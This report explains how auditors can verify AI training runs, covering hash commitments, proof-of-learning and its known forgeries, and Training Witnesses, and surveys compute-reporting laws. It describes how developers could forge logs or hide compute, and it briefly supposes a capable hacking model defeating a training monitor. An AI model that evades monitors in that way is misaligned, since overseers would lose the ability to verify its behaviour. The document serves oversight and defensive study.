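The easiest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in the file changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

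Before the run, the developer writes its forecast in a file, including the quantity, test text and interval needed to check it. The developer adds a long random string to the file, computes the file's hash, and either publishes the hash or sends it to an auditor, who records the date. When the run ends, the developer gives the file to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the original.

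The random string keeps the forecast secret. A forecast between 0.5 and 1.0, stated to three decimal places, has only about 500 possible values. Without the random string, a competitor who guessed the wording could hash all 500 versions and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that the forecast file existed on the publication date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the developer made the forecast honestly, or that the run hadn't already started, so the auditor needs separate evidence of the start date. The developer should also number its hashed forecasts and reveal all of them, so that it can't show only the most accurate one.

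### Logs that are hard to rewrite

The same method can protect a log while it grows. In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash:

h_k = H(h_(k−1), entry k)

H is the hash function and h_k is the hash after entry k. If someone changes entry 1,000, every later hash changes too. A developer that sends its newest hash to an auditor each day can't rewrite yesterday's entries unnoticed. Write-once storage, which blocks attempts to overwrite saved files, gives similar protection, but the auditor has to trust that the developer's administrators can't get around it.

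A variant called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash is left. This lets the developer show an auditor a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the rest.

A developer could still record false values. A program could subtract 0.02 from every loss before writing it down, and the chain would preserve the wrong numbers. To catch this, the auditor can require the log to include a hash of every checkpoint, then ask for a few checkpoints and measure their loss directly.

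Hashes of the weights also tie the log to a model. The hash of the released model's weights should match the last one in the log, so the log has to continue through post-training. If the developer merged several models, as the Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams did, the auditor can repeat the merge from the logged checkpoints with little computation.

### Replaying part of the run

Replaying the training is a stronger check because it tests whether the declared training could have produced the declared model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a record for this purpose. The record contains the model's weights at successive points in training, called checkpoints, along with a list of the data used between them, signatures of that data, and details such as the optimizer settings. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with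 the next checkpoint.

Replaying the whole run would cost as much as training the model, so the auditor replays a random sample of the segments between checkpoints. If a share q of the segments is false, the probability of finding at least one among n is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the auditor needs about 300 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that a false segment always fails when replayed. If it fails only half the time, the auditor has a 78% chance of catching at least one with 60 checks when 5% of the segments are false.

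The developer has to commit to all its checkpoints, for instance by publishing their hashes, before the auditor picks which segments to check. Otherwise the developer could prepare genuine records for those segments and invent the rest.

The compute needed to replay segments of a run depends on their length. Olmo 3's main pretraining run took about 690,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, replaying 60 segments would take about 9% of the run's compute. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it would take about 0.9%, but the developer would have to store about 6,900 checkpoints. At 12 bytes per weight, a common figure for the weights and optimizer state together, that is about 2,600 terabytes for a model with 32 billion weights. The K2-Horizon team deleted most of its checkpoints, so nobody can replay its runs in short segments anymore.

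### Why a replay does not match exactly

Two runs of the same training segment usually end with slightly different weights, even if nobody has tampered with either. Chips round every result, so the order in which they add numbers matters. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits. It computes 1,000 + 0.4 as 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. In a large run, many chips combine their results in an order that can vary with timing, hardware and software. The resulting differences can grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before.

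The auditor therefore has to accept an approximate match. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid proof-of-learning log as one in which every replayed step ends within a set distance, ε, of the recorded result. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average of ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖

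W₀ is the weights at the start of the segment, W is the developer's weights at the end, and Ŵ is the auditor's weights at the end. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If both versions moved a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor can set the error limit by replaying the same segment several times and measuring how much the results differ.

A strict limit rejects honest developers, while a loose one can let hidden changes through. The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the segment, and may be unable to get it if the developer uses its own specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a disputed segment itself and save checkpoints more often, repeating this until the remaining pieces are small enough for the auditor to check.

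### How attackers fooled proof-of-learning

The original scheme turned out to be weak. Criticisms of it include *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), and Choi and colleagues describe several of the published attacks. A developer can claim that training started from random weights when the starting weights were already close to those of the finished model. It can also make up training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each step moves the weights in a direction it chooses. The resulting record can pass a replay even though the developer made the model with other data.

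Jia and colleagues also designed proof-of-learning for a different purpose, which was to settle disputes over who owns a model. Their scheme therefore only has to stop a thief who uses less compute than the original training took. A leading developer accused of hiding its training data could use more.

Secrecy is another obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed proof-of-learning as a way to check that a developer had trained only on data from a public trust, but warned that companies may be reluctant to reveal their training transcripts and weights. OpenAI's four outside assessors can get most of what a replay requires, according to an announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but none of their assessments includes one.

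### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set out to make proof-of-learning safe against developers with plenty of compute. Their main defence removes the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed s that depends on the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

The d's are the training examples, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which produces completely different starting weights and a new data order. An attacker can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the attacker doesn't know when the example will appear in training. The last examples in the order become the held-out set, so the developer can't choose an easy set.

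The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint has seen the data that the developer lists for it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average held-out loss − loss on d

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" found that a model remembers text best just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. The paper's measure of this memory, M, is the loss on held-out text minus the loss on the training text. For example, if the held-out loss is 3.0 and the loss on last week's training text is 2.9, M is 0.1. If M doesn't rise at the checkpoint where the developer says it used the text, the auditor has reason to replay that segment of training.

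This test worked well against several kinds of forgery. In one, the attacker joined the start of one run to the end of another, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. In another, the attacker filled the gap between two checkpoints with weighted averages of them. Those averages gave an ordinary loss curve that would have passed an audit of the loss alone, but the memorization pattern disappeared.

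Memorization tests can't find secret extra data, because the auditor doesn't have the text to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment, and both additions moved the weights noticeably further than in neighbouring segments. Replaying the segment then exposed the change. A careful attacker could keep the movement normal by also leaving out some declared text, though the memorization test can detect missing text. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They didn't test anything as dilute as the 0.1% of virus-writing material in the earlier example, whose effect on the weights might be smaller than ordinary hardware noise.

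### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking onto the developer's own machines. A monitoring program runs alongside training and records fingerprints of the data, weights and optimizer state before and after every update in a signed hash chain. It uses these records to select about 1% of updates for checking, so the developer can't know in advance which ones it will pick. The program then repeats the calculation for each selected update and compares the results. Using the same hardware and compiled code avoids much of the mismatch that an outside auditor would face.

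Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q and hashes the much smaller product θQ to get a fingerprint. If Q has l columns, a change that leaves the product the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it affects. Liu and Sharma tried to change how a model with 100 million weights responded to chosen texts without changing its fingerprint. In their published results, checking the fingerprint detected every altered model.

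Their formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The repeat calculation compares only one randomly chosen weight, so if an attacker made a small edit to the weights and the fingerprint missed it, the edit would probably go undetected. Training on hidden data is harder to conceal because it also changes the optimizer's numbers, which the program compares in full.

Liu and Sharma report that an auditor would almost certainly detect hidden data if there were enough of it to corrupt a model, but they spread that data evenly through the run. If an auditor checks 1% of updates, the chance of checking at least one false update is 95% when there are 300 of them, but only 10% when there are ten. With batches as large as Olmo 3's, those ten updates could contain 80 million tokens.

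The two systems also ask different things of the developer and the auditor:

| | Choi and colleagues | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and Pythia models with up to 1 billion | GPT-style models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights |
| Extra work during training | Little beyond using the required seed and saving checkpoints | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory for the largest model |
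| Work for the auditor | About 1.3% of the training compute, plus any replays | Checking a stream of records on one processor core |
| What the auditor needs or assumes | The data, code and weights, and hardware like the developer's | A monitoring program that nobody can forge, and known starting weights |

For Olmo 3's main pretraining run, 1.3% of the computation would take 512 GPUs about a day. An overhead of 19% would have added more than eight days to the 44.5-day run, assuming the percentage stayed the same at that size.

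The assumption about the monitoring program is the weakest part of *Training Witnesses*. The program is disguised to make tampering difficult, but it runs on computers that the developer controls, and Liu and Sharma describe some of its protections as "best-effort". These protections may be enough to deter academics from cheating on a public leaderboard, which is their immediate aim. A company with skilled security engineers, or a model that hacks as well as Astra, would be much harder to stop. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would remove the need to trust it, but would be slower.

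The system can help find test questions in the training data because the record includes fingerprints of short passages. An auditor can search for a question's fingerprint without seeing the rest of the data. The search would miss a paraphrased question, which would have a different fingerprint. The leaderboard also doesn't verify how a developer scored its model on a test.

### Comparing the log with chips and electricity

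An auditor can replay a training run to confirm what the developer declared about it, but this doesn't show whether the developer declared every run. To check that, the auditor needs records of what all the developer's chips were doing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends counting all the compute that goes into developing a model.

Loss is a poor check on declared compute. In the earlier scaling-law example, doubling the compute would lower a reducible loss of 1.0 by only about 0.03. Slightly better data could have the same effect, so a developer could conceal half its compute without its final loss looking suspicious.

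Electricity use is a better check, especially if the figures come from the power company. If each of Olmo 3's GPUs drew 700 watts, the chips alone would have used about 680 megawatt-hours during the main pretraining run. A bill for far less than that would cast doubt on the log. A bill for more could mean that the developer ran something else, but the extra power could also have gone to cooling, idle machines or customers using other models. Sensors on individual racks, or devices that record traffic between chips, could help identify which.

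*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes logging every job on a company's chips. Each research job's entry would list its GPU-hours, chip type, time window, owner, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs it started. The company would sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't, estimate how much compute was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the second group, and a third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

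The log is meant to show whether a company is slowing its research, but it would also help with capability audits because it would include abandoned and secret branches. If its totals matched the number of chips the company owned, a run would be hard to leave out. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

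Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand determined cheating. Two of the attacks they worry about most are using outside compute and labelling capabilities research as something else. They estimate that with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. No company has yet built such a system, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

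An error of 6% might be acceptable for measuring a slowdown but is too large for finding a single dangerous run. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company with 100,000 GPUs could hide about 2 million GPU-hours in two weeks, enough for about 20 RL runs the size of R1-Zero's.

### Frontier models and RL

No published test of these methods comes close to frontier scale. Liu and Sharma trained their largest model on two GPUs and measured the overhead on 100 million tokens. The largest Llama 3 model has 200 times as many weights, and Meta trained it on thousands of GPUs, where crashes and restarts are routine. Those crashes are a problem because the security proof for *Training Witnesses* treats an aborted run as a failure, to stop a cheater from restarting until the random checks miss the cheating. A version for large runs would need a rule for ordinary crashes and rollbacks.

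Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing its data or weights, are further from practical use. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If that time grew in proportion to model size, proving the updates in Olmo 3's main pretraining run could take about 70 years. Another 2026 paper they cite, by Peigné and colleagues, argues that such proofs are possible for frontier training with dedicated hardware, but they describe it as a formal sketch.

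Work on these problems is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy, although he says he is not an expert. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says it is arguably harder to verify that training follows agreed limits than to verify that chips are only running permitted models.

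RL is harder to audit because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Nobody can hash that data in advance, so the seed that protects proof-of-training-data doesn't work, which is why Choi and colleagues exclude RL. Replaying the model's attempts is also difficult, since a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. An auditor could instead accept the recorded attempts provisionally, replay only the weight updates, and rerun the grader on a sample. The auditor would also have to check that the checkpoint was likely to produce those attempts. *Training Witnesses* should in principle work for any kind of update, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on pretraining.

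Even a log that passed every check would contain no evidence about abilities that nobody tested, but the auditor could test for them using checkpoints known to come from the logged training run.

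## What laws require developers to report about large training runs

As of December 2026, the main laws on large AI models deal with the total computation used in a training run. The European Union requires developers to report that total, and California, New York and South Korea use it to decide which developers or systems their laws cover. None of these laws lists loss curves among the records that a developer must submit.

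### Two ways to count compute

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain those duties and accept two ways of estimating training compute. One is the usual formula, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

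The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips reach. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware formula is accurate only if the utilisation figure is. Olmo 3's main pretraining run took about 977,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the run would have used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The token formula gives 1.1 × 10²⁴, which implies that utilisation averaged about 30%, counting time lost to crashes.

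A developer can always make the two formulas agree by calculating utilisation from its declared token count. The comparison is a check only if utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or the electricity bill.

The formulas' results can differ by much more for models that use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the weights, six times the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ with only the weights in use, a third of that level. The second figure is closer to the computation the chips performed, and the Commission offers the token formula only for models that use all their weights.

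Discarded work can also make the totals differ. When a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and repeats a stretch of training, the chips do extra work that a token count for the finished model may leave out. Some training software calculates intermediate values twice to save memory, which adds to the hardware total, although the Commission lets developers exclude it. The token formula omits the extra work of relating distant parts of very long documents.

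Developers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and an auditor would probably learn more from those notes than from the total.

### Federal rules in the United States

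President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created the first federal duty to report large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

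In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to report any run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The topics listed for those questions did not include predicted loss or test scores, though the department could also have asked about other matters of safety and reliability.

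The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the only general federal requirement for developers to report training compute.

Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can request a decision while a model is still under development, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not call for compute figures, forecasts, loss records or training logs, and it rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

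Thirty days of access to a model can give the government better evidence of its hacking ability than a loss curve could. But the government would not learn how quickly the ability developed, whether the developer expected it, or what data produced it.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the resulting framework secret. She argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model, which is impossible if both the test and the pass mark are classified. She also suspects that companies take part because resisting would be worse for them, which would make the scheme less voluntary than it appears.

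Congress has considered using a compute threshold again. De Mooy describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set the threshold at 10²⁶ and require transparency, independent audits and security tests. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### California, New York and Illinois

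California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or have started a run intended to use that many. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the compute threshold.

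A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

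The summaries about internal use are the most relevant to a training run because they can cover models that the public has never seen. But a developer can write such a summary without giving any test scores or test dates.

Although SB 53 depends on a compute threshold, it doesn't require developers to report their compute. If a company decides that training its model took just under 10²⁶ operations, it has nothing to file, and the state would have to find out about a mistake another way. Employees are one possible source, since the law protects those who report certain dangers.

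SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test every time compute doubles, skipping one could be a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general would then have good reason to want the training log. A company that promises only to test "regularly" risks much less, so the law gives developers some reason to be vague.

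*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind this design. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get powers to verify their claims. The report leaves open how detailed a framework needs to be, and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 does not itself require an outside audit.

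New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Like California, New York does not require developers to hire an outside auditor.

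Illinois' SB 315 also follows the Californian model, which *Trust but Verify* credits with inspiring similar frameworks in both states. An auditor checking compliance with this type of law would mainly compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. Training records would matter to that audit only if the framework relied on them, for instance by linking tests to compute.

### The EU's notification duty

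The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has applied since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the two-week deadline still applies under the amended Act.

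Developers reserve chips long before they start training, so the guidelines tell them to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. In the example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, the developer should notify the Commission by day 14 at the latest, when most of the training is still to come. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that the duty to notify start when the developer commits resources to pretraining, and that the rules define more clearly how certain the developer has to be.

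The notice only has to contain the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. A notice reading "3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from planned chip-hours at 40% utilisation" would cover the essentials.

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can argue that its model won't have high-impact capabilities. It should include the benchmark results it has achieved or expects, "for example based on scaling analyses". This is the only place where the guidelines mention the kind of forecast that developers make from smaller runs. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's size, data and training techniques. The developer must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

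If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A missed forecast could therefore have legal consequences, which makes the developer's forecast the closest thing in these laws to a registered forecast. But the developer has an interest in predicting a low score, so the Commission would also need the results of the smaller runs and the fitted formula to check the forecast.

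### How the EU counts RL, synthetic data and later changes

Under the guidelines' general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They have to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), even the data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models, it has to count the compute used to train each one.

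The annex on compute does not mention RL by name, but RL updates clearly count because the rule includes any compute that directly changes the weights. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate a model's attempts during RL counts. The most natural reading is that it does, because those attempts resemble private synthetic data.

That reading can greatly change the reported total. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, while training on it takes six. Suppose a developer generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on ten of them. For each weight and each token in an attempt's length, generating the attempts takes about 200 operations and training takes about 60. A developer that counted only the training would report about 23% of the total.

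Other exclusions create gaps. Developers can leave out failed experiments, tests of the model, the training of reward models (which score attempts during RL), and the training of a larger "parent" model that teaches a smaller one. A company could therefore train a very large model, use it to teach a small one, and declare a total for the small model that includes the teaching material but not the parent's training. The parent would have to meet the Act's requirements separately if the company put it on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if the model is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, so a parent used only in research might not have to meet the requirements.

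Further training by the original developer, before or after release, counts towards the model's total training compute. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An RL run like R1-Zero's, which made the model much better at mathematics, would be far below the one-third threshold.

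The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The one-third figure is only indicative, because the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### Technical documents and the Code of Practice

Apart from the notification, developers have to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The contents listed in Annex XI of the Act include the number of weights, the design of the model and training process, the origin and selection of the data, the compute used, the training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of systemic-risk models also have to describe their evaluations and results in detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers have to keep the documentation up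 to date throughout the model's life, and that open-source models are not exempt if they pose systemic risk.

An auditor could check these figures against one another, but a company can comply with Annex XI by giving totals. It doesn't have to provide loss over time, a list of restarts or the checkpoints.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They have to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind each estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

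The AI Office could check these forecasts of dangerous abilities against what happens. If a company expected its models to reach the next tier of hacking ability in late 2028 and they reached it in early 2027, the AI Office would know that the company had expected progress to be too slow. But the estimates cover a company's models in general, so they don't commit it to a prediction about any particular training run, and the company defines the tiers itself.

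Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other changes. Before release, they send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and generally have to involve independent evaluators. They don't have to involve these evaluators if, for example, they can show that the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

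*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

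The AI Office started using these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In Mondaq's description, neither set focused on training compute or loss.

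The Commission could probably still obtain a loss curve if it had a good reason. Article 91 allows it to require any additional information it needs to establish whether a developer complies, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answer isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. For example, if a developer claimed that a model was too weak to pose systemic risk, the AI Office could ask for the logs behind that claim, then test the model.

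It is unclear how often the Commission will go that far. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the Commission prefers technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers in reserve in case those fall short. The guidelines also encourage developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training. Those conversations may give officials a better view of a run than any required document, but outsiders can't check what the officials saw.

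### South Korea and a comparison of the rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how much they affect people. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so these duties initially had little force.

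| Rule | Compute | Loss records | Forecasts | Results from tests during training | Who receives the information | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | Runs above 10²⁶ operations | Not listed | Planned runs, not abilities | Red-team results, at no fixed stage | Commerce Department | No set audit procedure |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026, voluntary) | No | No | No | No, but the government can assess models under development | Federal agencies led by the National Security Agency | The government tests the model, not its training records |
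| California's SB 53 | Threshold only, no figure to report | No | No | Only summaries of risk assessments | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general can sue; no required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Threshold only, no figure to report | No | No | Only summaries of risk assessments | The public and the Department of Financial Services | State authorities; no required audit |
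| EU AI Act | Yes, within two weeks and in technical documents | Not listed, but the Commission may request them | Compute; expected test scores if the developer contests its classification | Evaluation results, but no fixed tests during training | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office can demand information and test the model |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Not listed | Dates for reaching higher risk tiers | Yes, at points the developer chooses | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases |
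| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | Results of risk management, at no fixed stage | Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry |

### Whether compute is a good threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds value them mainly because they are practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers can estimate compute before training and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold exempts small companies and applies mainly to those that can afford lawyers and safety staff. A capability test offers none of these advantages before training, because there is no model to test yet.

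Critics reply that compute is less clear-cut than it looks. *GPAI Consultation*, a response from the German research information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, reported that the number of weights was usually published for a sample of models, but the number of training tokens was harder to find. This matters more to outsiders than to developers, who know their own token counts. The counting rules are a bigger problem, because two honest companies could disagree about whether to include RL attempts. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented, but not necessarily what share of the chips' work went into one model.

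Supporters can accept this and still prefer compute. Training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands, so an error of 30%, or even a factor of two, matters only for models near the threshold. Better counting rules would resolve many of the remaining disputes. Agreeing on whether a model is "dangerously good" at biology would be much harder.

The more serious objection is that compute is a weak guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks. R1-Zero is strong in mathematics but would be well below the EU threshold by the more realistic count. Better algorithms and data weaken the link further each year. If the 44-fold efficiency gain from Patel and Han's small experiments held at a larger scale, a developer in 2025 could have matched a 2019-style run of 10²⁵ FLOP with about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

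*Training Compute Thresholds* also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The usual defence is that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. De Mooy, who criticises relying on compute alone, agrees that compute can be used to screen models but not to define risk. A screen can tolerate some false alarms, but missing dangerous models is a much more serious failure, and developers can deliberately plan a run to stay just below the threshold.

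The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, which partly makes up for the models that the threshold misses. However, officials first have to suspect that the model is unusually capable. A second study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying such models by combining results from varied benchmarks into a single measure of capability. This could catch efficient models that fall below the threshold. But it needs test results, so it can't replace an early warning, and a developer could make a model look weaker by testing it badly.

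False alarms are increasing too. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

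Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt models of Llama 3.1's size, but also more efficient models that may be dangerous. Lowering it would do the opposite. Erben and colleagues suggest regular reviews with expert advice, which would keep the threshold current but not remove this trade-off.

Other triggers could cover some of what compute thresholds miss. De Mooy wants the government to combine a public compute or capability screen with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for major changes after pretraining. The checks for major changes would help most with reasoning models. For example, a rule requiring developers to report every new RL run above 1% of pretraining compute would have covered R1-Zero's run before it began.
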